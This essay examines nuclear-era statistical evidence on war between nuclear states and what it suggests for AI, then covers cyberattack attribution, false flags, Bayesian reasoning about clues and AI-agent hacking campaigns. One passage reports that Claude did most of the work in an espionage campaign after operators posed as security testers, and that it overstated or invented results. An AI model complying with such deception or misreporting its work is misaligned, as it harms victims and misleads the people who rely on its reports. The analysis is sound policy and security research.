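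Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. In an earlier article about their work, Bell and Miller (2013) blamed a computational error for the figure in the millions. Rauchhaus's data, as set out in *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020), contain 62 wars in the 454,814 pair-years in which at least one state lacked nuclear weapons, and none in the 805 in which both had them. Counts like these can produce such a figure in logistic regression, which estimates how much a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. If one group has no wars, a bigger reduction always fits the data slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite, and the computer stops at a huge, arbitrary number.

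Whether zero wars in 805 pair-years is impressive depends on how often these pairs would have fought without the bomb.

| Assumed chance of war per pair per year | Wars expected in 805 pair-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014% (the rate for all other pairs) | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 2% |
| 1% | 8 | 0.03% |

These sums simplify by treating every pair-year as independent. The absence of war is strong evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war, as Waltz argued, if the last row is right, but almost no evidence if the first row is right. India and Pakistan fought three wars between 1947 and 1971, so even 1 per cent is too low for them, while any of these figures is probably too high for Britain and France. Bell and Miller also point out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight, because most are far apart and even a conventional war between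 great powers would be ruinous.

Statistical corrections do not solve this problem. In the simplest case, a common one is equivalent to adding half an observation to each of the four cells of the table (war or no war, two nuclear states or not). With Rauchhaus's counts, the rate of war between nuclear states becomes 0.5 in 806, about four and a half times the rate for other pairs. Beiser-McGrath, using rounded rates, gets six times. The correction therefore yields an estimate that nuclear weapons make war more likely, even though the data contain no wars between nuclear states. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, had already warned that this correction often puts too much prior information into the estimate and makes it look more precise than it should.

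The coding of a single conflict can have a similar effect. India and Pakistan fought near the Kashmiri town of Kargil in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons. If Kargil counts as a war, the record becomes one war in about 805 pair-years, roughly nine times the rate for other pairs. Researchers usually require 1,000 battle deaths to call a conflict a war. India's official toll is 527, and Pakistan's army published the names of 453 dead in 2010, for a total of 980. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which Bailo and Goldsmith cite, puts the total above 1,000, and Pakistan probably lost more than the 453 its army named.

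Bell and Miller were right that the data could not support Rauchhaus's estimate. But they had too few cases to show that nuclear weapons have no effect on war, and they accept that the weapons may still deter some wars, such as wars of conquest.

### Pairs with one holder

Pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons matter a great deal for AI, because a state that acquires a frontier-class model will at first face many more states without one than with one. In these pairs, Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict but no more war, whereas Rauchhaus had found more of both. Bell and Miller think the extra disputes arise because nuclear-armed states expand their interests and quarrel with countries they had not fought before. They found little sign of states using the bomb as a shield while attacking stronger opponents that had previously deterred them. If this held for Iran, a bomb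 would bring it new disputes with other states in the Gulf or the wider Middle East, but would not increase its conflict with Israel, the United States, Iraq or Saudi Arabia.

In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, Suh (2022) traced Bell and Miller's result to two modelling choices. They included every pair of states in the world and pooled all the observations, which mixes differences between pairs with changes within a pair over time. The United States, for example, became a global power and a nuclear power in the same few years, and it would have had more disputes than Bolivia even without the bomb. In a pooled comparison, disputes that come from being a global power can easily look like effects of the bomb.

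When Suh used methods that allow for such differences, the emboldening effect was no longer robust. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to start military disputes, and they were less likely to be the target of one. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (2022), a shorter account by Suh, adds that they were less likely to be targeted whether or not the opponent had nuclear weapons too. One possible reason is that a nuclear threat is easier to believe from a government defending its own territory than from one seizing someone else's. Suh also warns against attributing everything nuclear-armed states do to their weapons, since North Korea tended to stage provocations around American elections before it had nuclear weapons.

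Suh's objection to pooling is persuasive, but the alternative, comparing states before and after they acquired nuclear weapons, relies on few cases. Only ten states have ever acquired them, counting South Africa, and several did so in the unusual first years of the Cold War.

*Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), a study of all international crises from 1945 to 2000, gives some support to the deterrent effect. It found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in turning to violence, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States with a nuclear programme but no weapon yet were more prone to crises. This fits the transition view, but states often start such programmes because they are already in disputes with their neighbours.

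### The stability-instability paradox

In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance makes conventional conflict more likely. If neither side expects a clash to become nuclear, each can start one with less risk. Rauchhaus found support for this idea, known as the stability-instability paradox. Bell and Miller found none after accounting for how often each pair had fought before both states had the bomb. Pakistan, for example, sought the bomb because of its conflict with India, so without this adjustment researchers might mistake that conflict for an effect of the bomb.

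Bailo and Goldsmith object that even an adjusted comparison uses thousands of irrelevant pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, which are not a useful guide to what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons. They instead built an artificial comparison for each of three rivalries. For India and Pakistan, they took 1990 as the year both became nuclear states and searched for a weighted mixture of other pairs whose record of conflict before 1990 closely matched that of India and Pakistan. The mixture was 56.5 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32.4 per cent Greece and Turkey, and 11.1 per cent Latin American pairs. They used its record after 1990 to estimate how much conflict India and Pakistan would have had if they had not both had nuclear weapons.

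Bailo and Goldsmith also used a model by the game theorist Robert Powell to predict which rivalries should show the paradox. In Powell's model, a state that uses more conventional force has a better chance of winning a limited fight but also runs a greater risk of nuclear war. This risk can hold back the stronger side, which would otherwise defeat any challenge. A weaker state that cares more about the dispute can exploit this, as Pakistan might over Kashmir or North Korea against the United States. India and China cared less about their border after the 1960s, so Bailo and Goldsmith expected no increase in conflict there.

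Only India and Pakistan fitted the paradox. Conflict between them rose sharply after 1990, while their stand-in's level hardly changed. Conflict between China and India after 1988 stayed close to their stand-in's level, as expected. Conflict between North Korea and the United States after 2006 was lower than their stand-in's, contrary to the prediction.

This design is better than comparing India and Pakistan with the whole world, but it still provides only weak evidence. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, so the stand-in may be calmer than a non-nuclear India and Pakistan would have been. An uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir also began in 1989 and would have strained relations with or without nuclear weapons. The score treats all conflicts with over 1,000 deaths alike and averages over five years, so the years around Kargil rank above the much bloodier wars of 1965 and 1971.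 The jump therefore shows that violence became more frequent, as the paradox predicts, but not that it became deadlier.

The other two cases are even weaker evidence. The data cover North Korea as a nuclear state for only four years, 2007 to 2010. In March 2010 a torpedo, almost certainly North Korean, sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. These deaths do not count in the score for North Korea and the United States because the sailors were South Korean. A state may use its nuclear weapons to deter a great power while it attacks that power's ally, and data on single pairs of states will miss this. The data also end a decade before the 2020 fighting between Indian and Chinese soldiers in the Himalayas, which killed at least twenty Indians.

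### New and experienced holders

Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that states that have just acquired nuclear weapons are significantly more likely to respond in kind to a military challenge, and that other states are more likely to respond in kind to theirs. Both effects reverse as a state's time with nuclear weapons increases. This finding is the most direct statistical support for the transition view.

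The effect of experience is hard to separate from that of history, however, because the states that have had nuclear weapons longest are also great powers and gained much of their experience during the Cold War. Conclusions about China also depend on the period examined. In March 1969, less than five years after China's first nuclear test, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol. Optimists argue that China's foreign policy became more cautious once it had the bomb, according to Good Authority, a political science blog, but that caution came after the ambush. The delay fits Horowitz's pattern, though by the time China became more cautious it also had new reasons to be, including better relations with Washington.

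### India and Pakistan since 1998

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. The next winter, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the season. The posts overlooked the road that supplies the Ladakh region. India discovered the soldiers in May 1999 and attacked with infantry, artillery and, from 26 May, aircraft. Pakistan's government at first claimed the soldiers were Kashmiri militants. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* describes Kargil as one of only two cases in which the forces of two nuclear-armed states had fought each other, along with the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969. Soviet pilots also secretly fought Americans over Korea, which would be a third case.

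India had crossed into Pakistani territory in 1965 and 1971 but did not this time. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint*, the cabinet forbade ground and air forces to cross the Line of Control and never lifted the ban, even as early attacks failed and the army prepared a counteroffensive elsewhere. By early July Indian troops had retaken key peaks. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington, where President Clinton pressed him on 4 July to withdraw. The fighting ended later that month.

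Scholars still disagree about why India held back. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation for the absence of full-scale war, while the Bulletin's article argues that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence. Bailo and Goldsmith compare Paul Kapur's explanation with Sumit Ganguly's. Kapur relies on India's army chief, who recalled that politicians wanted international support. Ganguly replies that world opinion could not have restrained an angry country with an election coming, so fear of Pakistan's bomb must have done so. He reaches this conclusion by elimination and admits that no public statement settles the matter. The army chief's account is direct testimony, but generals are usually reluctant to say that an enemy deterred them.

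It is just as hard to know whether the bomb encouraged Pakistan to attack. Benazir Bhutto said that Pakistan saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent to war with India, and Kapur treats this as evidence that the capability emboldened Pakistan. Bailo and Goldsmith reply that wanting to deter an attack doesn't imply wanting to launch one, and that Bhutto was out of office in 1999. Bhutto later said that she had turned down a similar plan in the 1990s. If so, the idea was older than the tests, and changes in Pakistan's leadership may explain the timing of the attack better than the tests do.

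India continued to hold back for some years. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, it kept several hundred thousand troops near the border for months but did not invade, and it did not strike Pakistan after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a Nautilus Institute paper, credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale conflict since 1998, but describes India responding with increasing force in the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025. In 2016 Indian commandos raided across the Line of Control. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan proper, which Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, call the first use of air power by one nuclear state against the undisputed territory of another.

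The 2025 crisis went further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Indian tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said militants used, several of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though India has not said how many it lost. Both sides then used drones and artillery. On 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases. Pakistani officials said that the body that controls the nuclear arsenal would meet, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned.

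A ceasefire took effect that afternoon. President Trump announced it and claimed the credit, and Pakistan thanked him. India insists that nobody mediated and that the ceasefire followed a call from Pakistan's director of military operations to his Indian counterpart. The accounts are partly compatible, because Vice President Vance and Secretary of State Rubio had helped calm both governments by telephone, while the two armies still had a direct line on which to settle the terms. Each government could also tell its public that it had won, which made stopping easier. China had helped arm Pakistan, which flew Chinese fighters with Chinese missiles, and a senior Indian general later said that China had also given Pakistan live information on Indian deployments.

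The two governments together reported fewer than 100 deaths on their own sides. By the usual threshold, a future dataset will record no war for 2025, although two nuclear states bombed each other's air bases. Neither army has invaded the other's heartland in six crises since the tests, as optimists can point out, but pessimists can reply that the targets have moved from a disputed ridge to the edge of a nuclear headquarters. The record only partly fits the transition view. The deadliest clash came within about a year of the tests, as its adherents would expect, but the two governments have since become bolder with experience. Narang and Sagan say it was largely luck that nothing worse happened. Luck surely played some part, but six crises that all stopped short of invasion are some evidence that both governments also wanted to stop.

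### How far the record carries over to AI

Critics of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI usually focus on arms control. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, mainly argue that nuclear-style controls would fail, but one of their objections bears directly on war. They argue that possessing even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is, so there is no comparable threshold for a state to cross. They allow that superintelligence might create one.

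The contrast is real but overstated. Bell and Miller cite Vipin Narang's finding that nuclear weapons deter conventional attacks only if a state arranges its forces for that purpose, as Pakistan has. India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 showed that even those forces do not deter every attack. The bomb's effect therefore also comes in degrees, though a state's first bomb still matters far more than any single improvement in an AI model.

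Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they give the comparison more credit. Both technologies could cause catastrophes, both developed amid competition between great powers, and both carry a risk of miscalculation. Making either one from scratch takes physical inputs that few possess. But they say that the advantages of AI, unlike those of nuclear weapons, do not level off. This matters for the transition view because rivals may never have a settled balance to get used to. If experience calmed nuclear states because the weapons stayed much the same, Horowitz's finding is better evidence that AI will be dangerous early on than that the danger will later fade.

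Nuclear weapons can be counted, and governments usually learn roughly when a rival has acquired them. Even so, Bailo and Goldsmith had to choose among several dates for North Korea, which declared itself a nuclear state in 2005, tested a device in 2006 and gave more convincing evidence of a usable warhead in 2013. A state that downloads an AI model need not test or declare anything. Suh's finding that other states pick fewer disputes with nuclear-armed ones is the most reassuring of the statistical results, but it is less reassuring about AI because opponents cannot be careful around a capability they do not know about.

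The bomb is also hard to copy, so pairs of nuclear-armed rivals emerged slowly. In both 1999 and 2025, senior American officials could focus on a single crisis in South Asia. If many rivals acquired powerful AI models in the same year, outside powers might face several such crises at once, perhaps while worrying about the security of their own networks.

There is no recorded case of an anonymous nuclear attack, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The nearest parallel is the shooting at Pahalgam. No one doubted that an attack had taken place, but India and Pakistan disagreed about who was behind it, and India struck Pakistan fifteen days later.

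The parts of the nuclear record that depend least on the bomb's destructive power are the most likely to apply to AI. Violence is concentrated in a few old rivalries, and there is no obvious reason for AI to change that. If Bell and Miller are right that states get into new disputes when they can reach more countries, AI could have a similar effect, because hackers can reach distant countries more easily than armies can. But given Suh's reanalysis, this is a possibility to watch for rather than an established pattern.

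The stability-instability paradox applies mainly to states that have nuclear weapons. If India and Pakistan used AI to attack each other's networks, their history suggests they would test how far they could go. For pairs without nuclear weapons, such as Egypt and Ethiopia, the nuclear record offers little guidance on what would stop a clash.

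## Finding who carried out a cyberattack

After a blackout, investigators may first have to find out whether there was an attack at all, which was clear after the shooting at Pahalgam. The political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that investigators can gradually reduce their uncertainty about who carried out an attack, but have no guarantee of finding the answer. How far they get depends on their skill, the time they have and how much their government cares about the answer.

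Rid and Buchanan describe the search for an attacker in layers. Technicians ask how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts compare the attack with earlier ones to work out what kind of operation it belongs to, and officials ask who was responsible and why. What each group learns guides the others. If technicians find that the intruders ignored customers' bank details and copied the plans of turbine controls, officials will look for a state preparing sabotage rather than a criminal gang.

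### Five kinds of evidence

Investigators look for technical traces that intruders left on the victim's machines, such as malicious programs and logs of the commands they ran. They also examine the servers, internet addresses and accounts the intruders used, which hackers often reuse because setting up new ones takes time and money. Work habits can also help identify a group, including recurring mistakes, the language of notes in the code, and working hours. In 2014 the security company FireEye found that a Russian group had built about 89 per cent of its malware during the working day in Moscow's time zone. Motive narrows the list of suspects further, since few governments would want, for example, the turbine plans of a small, distant country. A government may also have secret intelligence from inside the attacker's networks. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch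 spies had broken into a Russian group's network in 2014 and used a hacked security camera to watch its members come and go.

Some of this evidence is easier to fake than the rest. Copying a program is easy once a security company has published it. Working Moscow office hours for a year is tedious but possible. Nobody can give someone else a motive, though an impostor can attack at a moment when someone else has one. It would be very hard to plant false orders inside a rival government's network for another country's spies to find.

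Secret intelligence is the hardest evidence to publish, because publishing it shows the attacker where the spies are. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, less than a month after the attack came to light. Many security specialists found the public evidence thin. The New York Times later reported that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had been inside North Korean networks for years.

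### From a machine to a government

After tracing a cyberattack to a machine, investigators must still establish who used it and whether a government gave the order. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains of two platforms, QScan and QTRouter, that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against American infrastructure. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices. QTRouter sent the hackers' traffic through devices they had already taken over, so a victim who traced an intrusion would find a device belonging to someone else. According to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026), the group had exploited devices in more than 130 countries, and its attacks could seem to come from other countries or even from local attackers. A government that relied only on the location of the device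 could have blamed any of those countries.

The FBI went further, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). It linked the platforms to a group it calls QTFY, the group to a private company in Nanjing, and the company to customers that included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. This is a strong case that the Chinese state benefited. Proving which customer ordered a particular intrusion would take more evidence, because a company leaves similar traces whichever customer it is working for.

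Some contractors also work without orders. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officials and employees of the company i-Soon, for hacking at the direction of two Chinese ministries. Prosecutors said i-Soon also broke into some networks on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to the government. International law generally holds a state responsible for private hackers only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. An investigator could correctly identify the hackers behind a break-in and the government that later bought the data, but still wrongly conclude that the government had ordered it.

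Hackers who work for a government may also hack for their own gain. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned six people who it said hacked for Iran's intelligence ministry, and accused two of them of stealing data from an Iranian telecommunications company. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, wonders whether the accusation is genuine, because the Treasury published no evidence for it and might have wanted to sow distrust in Tehran. If the accusation is true, a foreign victim of the same two men could easily have mistaken a private theft for an Iranian government operation.

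A case from this summer shows how easily a government could blame another state for an individual's attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker in the city of Zhuhai who had persistently attacked a Malaysian government body over several days. Unit 42 calls the hacker an opportunist and self-described security researcher, and does not link the attacks to the Chinese state. But an official in Kuala Lumpur who knew only the hacker's language, location and target might well have suspected Beijing, because Malaysia and China have a territorial dispute in the South China Sea.

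### Two false flags

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled the Games' website, wireless network and parts of the ticketing system. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and soon found resemblances to North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware. The best clue pointed to North Korea. Programs often contain a hidden record of the software used to build them, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in a known North Korean program.

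Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the record listed older development tools than the rest of the malware required, so somebody must have copied it from the North Korean program. This showed that the clue was false but didn't identify the forger. Other researchers traced the attackers' infrastructure to earlier Russian operations, and about two weeks after the ceremony American officials told The Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The motive also fitted Russia better, because the Olympic authorities had barred it from competing under its own flag over doping, while North Korea had sent a delegation to the Games. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack.

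In the second case, disclosed by the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in October 2019, a Russian group called Turla took over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them against targets in more than 35 countries, mostly in the Middle East. An investigator could have traced some of these intrusions to genuine Iranian malware and a genuine Iranian server, with no forged record to reveal the deception. But Turla had also scanned the internet for computers the Iranians had already infected, which the Iranians themselves would have had less need to do. The two agencies concluded that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla was using their tools. Turla may have wanted access to the victims more than a disguise, but the effect on an investigator would have been the same.

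Even the British centre at first attributed two of the tools to Turla, and only later learned that they were probably Iranian. Both cases are reassuring about what skilled investigators can do given time, but they are a biased sample, because a false flag that fully succeeds is never recorded as one.

### How much a clue is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows what better imitation would do. Suppose that A's investigators initially give a probability of 0.7 that B, an old rival, attacked the power grid. They then find B's tools on the grid's computers. The chance of finding them is 0.8 if B did it and 0.4 if someone else did, since other hackers sometimes copy B. The updated probability is

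(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.56 / 0.68 = 0.82

Now suppose AI makes B's tools much easier to imitate, and the 0.4 rises to 0.75. The result is 0.56 / 0.785 = 0.71, so the investigators have learned almost nothing from the discovery.

The strength of a clue depends on the ratio between the chance of seeing it if B attacked and the chance of seeing it if someone else did. That ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.07. Three independent clues with a ratio of 2 would raise the probability that B attacked from 0.7 to about 0.95. With a ratio of 1.07, it would take about 33 clues to do the same. Real clues are also seldom independent, because an attacker who copies B's tools will probably copy its working hours too.

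If more states had powerful AI, A would also start out less sure that B was responsible. Suppose A initially considers B seven times as likely as any other single suspect. With three other suspects, the probability that B did it is 7 out of 10, the 0.7 used in the example. Each additional capable state adds a suspect and lowers that probability.

| Other suspects | Probability for B before the evidence | After finding B's tools, if imitation is hard (0.4) | After finding B's tools, if imitation is easy (0.75) |
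|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, B is still by far the most likely single culprit, because each of the others has a probability below 0.05. A government that insisted on naming somebody would name B and be wrong about two times in three.

The table probably overstates how much new holders would lower the probability that B is guilty, because most of them would have no reason to black out A. A state with a seventieth of B's motive would hardly change that probability. Strong evidence can also raise it. If A's spies find an order that is a hundred times more likely to exist if B is guilty than if B is innocent, the probability rises from 0.35 to 0.98. Rich states with large intelligence services can therefore tolerate more imitation than poor ones.

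If troops are massing on the border, state A's leaders may instead start with a 0.9 probability that state B carried out the attack. Finding B's easily imitated tools then raises that probability only to 0.91, but the leaders may see the discovery as confirmation.

Capable attackers can also avoid leaving familiar tools. In the first version of the example, failing to find B's tools would cut the probability that B did it from 0.70 to 0.44, which might be enough to hold A back. But if B writes new tools for every operation, which AI makes easier, failing to find its old ones would no longer lower that probability. Uren describes a cyberespionage group that the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite. It used seven families of malware against governments in Central Asia, five of them previously undocumented. Two of the families share an overall design but differ in programming language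 and internal structure, and Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI model one specification and had it write the program twice. Leftover test functions in the malware also suggest that AI helped, though a more careful group could remove them. Bitdefender attributed all seven families to one group but linked that group to China with only medium confidence.

When an attack required a large, skilled team, investigators used to be able to rule out most of the world's hackers. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that criminals as well as states increasingly use AI to automate attacks and carry them out at scale. Very simple attacks are already hard to trace without AI, because so many people could carry them out. The internet security company DomainTools examined sabotage of industrial refrigeration systems that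 were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. It found a link to Russia plausible but unproven, because anyone who came across the systems could have sabotaged them.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its model Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, a handful of them successfully. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

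Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state but did not publish its evidence for that link, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. Anthropic could see the operators' instructions, their accounts and all the targets at once, while each victim could see only its own network. Over ten days, the company mapped the operation, closed the accounts and warned victims. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform.

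Victims would have had less evidence of who attacked them than in an ordinary espionage case. The group relied overwhelmingly on widely available testing tools, which anyone could have used. The timing of activity is also a weaker clue to the attackers' location when an AI agent can work through the night. The people who briefly step in to approve its next steps may still keep office hours, but the AI provider can see those approvals much more easily than the victim can.

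No AI provider is known to have seen the attack on Taiwan in July 2026. Over four days, as many as eight AI agents worked in parallel, mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream learned of the attack from an online archive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026), the archive held 1,395 files, and the attackers had built their system from two free agent frameworks, which are programs that let a language model carry out long tasks. Dream could not determine which model they had used.

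Many people suspected China, which was a likely source even before any evidence from this attack. Taiwan's security bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). But the digital ministry said only that the attack came from overseas. Neither the ministry nor Dream would confirm where it originated, Liu reports in CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. The ministry said it had fully investigated the source, so it may know more than it has published.

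Public findings in four recent investigations reached different levels:

| Case | Machines or accounts | People | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, 2025 | Accounts at Anthropic | A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 | China, with no published evidence for the link |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Agents' files recovered, model unknown | Not named | None named by Taiwan or Dream |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | The hacker's own workspace | One person, known by aliases | None alleged |
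| QScan and QTRouter, August 2026 | Hijacked devices in more than 130 countries | The group QTFY and a Nanjing company | China's security ministry and army, as customers |

The most complete case, which does not involve AI agents, also took the longest, because the group had worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018. Uren lists two similar networks of hijacked devices that American authorities had already disrupted. The first had been active for nearly two years and the second for more than four. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes the second as more than 200,000 consumer devices. These periods overstate how long attribution takes, because investigators often watch a network before they shut it down. One company had tracked QTRouter for a year. Still, a government deciding how to respond to a blackout would want an answer within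 days.

### What the provider can no longer see

Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, expects more cases like the Taiwanese one. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI changes who can detect an attacker. American companies look for misuse of their models and publish what they find. The companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use, so the authorities lose sight of hackers who switch to those models. Attackers who run a model on their own machines are even harder to detect, because no company receives their requests.

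Lee's main evidence is a finding by the Taiwanese company TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks (Bloomberg, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). TeamT5's chief analyst described the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as fairly powerful, with very weak safeguards against hacking. This is good evidence that state hackers are moving to Chinese models, but it does not show that the attacks became harder to attribute, and TeamT5 evidently could still tell which groups were responsible.

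Using a Chinese model is also different from running one locally. The hacker in Zhuhai sent requests straight to DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek probably had records that would have interested investigators, but those records would be held by a company in China. If another country's hackers used the same service to attack Taiwan, Beijing might be able to identify them while Taipei could not.

Attackers who run a model on their own hardware leave no record of its use with an outside company, but the hardware is expensive if the model is large. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Tait, a former specialist at Britain's signals intelligence agency, as saying that the leading companies' models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". Tait was dismissing the fear that a model could copy itself around the internet, but the same requirement would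 force many criminals to rent computing power from a company that keeps records. It would hardly restrain a government, which could easily afford the few chips needed to run one copy of an open-weight model.

But Lee may overstate the value of provider records. Investigators managed without them in most cases before 2025, including Olympic Destroyer and Turla. Attackers can also keep their identities out of the records more easily than Anthropic's success suggests. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that pass on requests to American models and make the real user hard to trace. A provider might then see that somebody is attacking a power company without learning who. So local models take away a new and already incomplete source of evidence.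 The loss is greatest for small states, which could have asked an American company for help but have no spies inside foreign networks.

### What investigators gain

AI agents usually document their attacks more thoroughly than human hackers do. Claude produced detailed records of every stage of the 2025 campaign so that one operator could take over from another, and Dream reconstructed the Taiwanese attack from the attacking agents' working files. An intelligence service that gets into the attacker's network may now find a list of targets, a log of each step and perhaps the original instructions, even if the model ran locally.

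Agents also make mistakes that expose their owners. The Zhuhai hacker took care to empty folders after use and limit the storage of AI conversations. But when the hacker sent a command by Telegram, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and opened the entire workspace to the internet. Unit 42 notes that these traces would not have existed if a person had done the work by hand. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government and financial* (2026) reports that in June researchers at the company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing operators' logs from another campaign, which had targeted governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. The security company Trend Micro used leaked conversations with an AI agent and details from two published reports to establish that a single group had broken into six Mexican government bodies.

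These cases are encouraging, but investigators found the campaigns because the operators were careless, and a disciplined state service would leave fewer files behind. A forger could also use a model to fabricate an archive, including many plausible logs in another country's language. The Taiwan archive was probably genuine, because the government's own monitoring had independently detected the attack, but that detection does not confirm every detail about who carried it out.

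AI also helps investigators. Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data from the 2025 campaign. Models are well suited to tasks such as comparing a new program with thousands of old ones, and faster analysis could matter more than better analysis if leaders have to decide within days. But during the attacks Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A model could mislead an investigator in the same way, by confidently linking two unrelated groups. That mistake could take years to discover, whereas attackers can test a password immediately.

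How hard it is to identify the attacker may depend on the kind of attack. In a long espionage campaign, investigators have months of traces and many chances to catch a mistake. They have very little to work with after a single act of sabotage that used new tools and an AI model run on the attacker's own computers, and that is when a government would be most impatient for an answer.

### Proposals for shared attribution

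If evidence becomes weaker and there are more suspects, governments could pool their evidence. Companies already do this informally. Unit 42 and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence on the Zhuhai hacker. When Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI replied that its own systems had already flagged and disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

Microsoft proposed in 2016 that experts from governments, companies and universities examine evidence of major attacks together, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency examines nuclear programmes. *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a RAND study that Microsoft sponsored, instead recommended a global consortium with no government members, so that no state could steer its findings. The consortium would publish its evidence and methods for others to check, and governments would decide how to respond.

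Leaving governments out makes the consortium more independent but deprives it of secret intelligence, the evidence that attackers can least undermine by imitating someone else. If governments take part, they may agree on the facts but still disagree on whom to name. In July 2021 the United States blamed hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security for attacks on Microsoft's email software. That day, the European Union said only that the activity came from Chinese territory.

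Pooling evidence can also create false confidence. If two allies each announce that they have found B's tools, but both rely on the same security company's analysis, there is still only one clue. Counting it twice would wrongly raise the probability in the first example from 0.82 to 0.90. A shared inquiry should therefore record where each piece of evidence came from, and it could publish separate findings about the machine, the group and the government, each with its own level of confidence. This would have helped Poland after the attack on its energy sector, when investigators agreed much more readily that Russia was responsible than on which Russian agency had done it.

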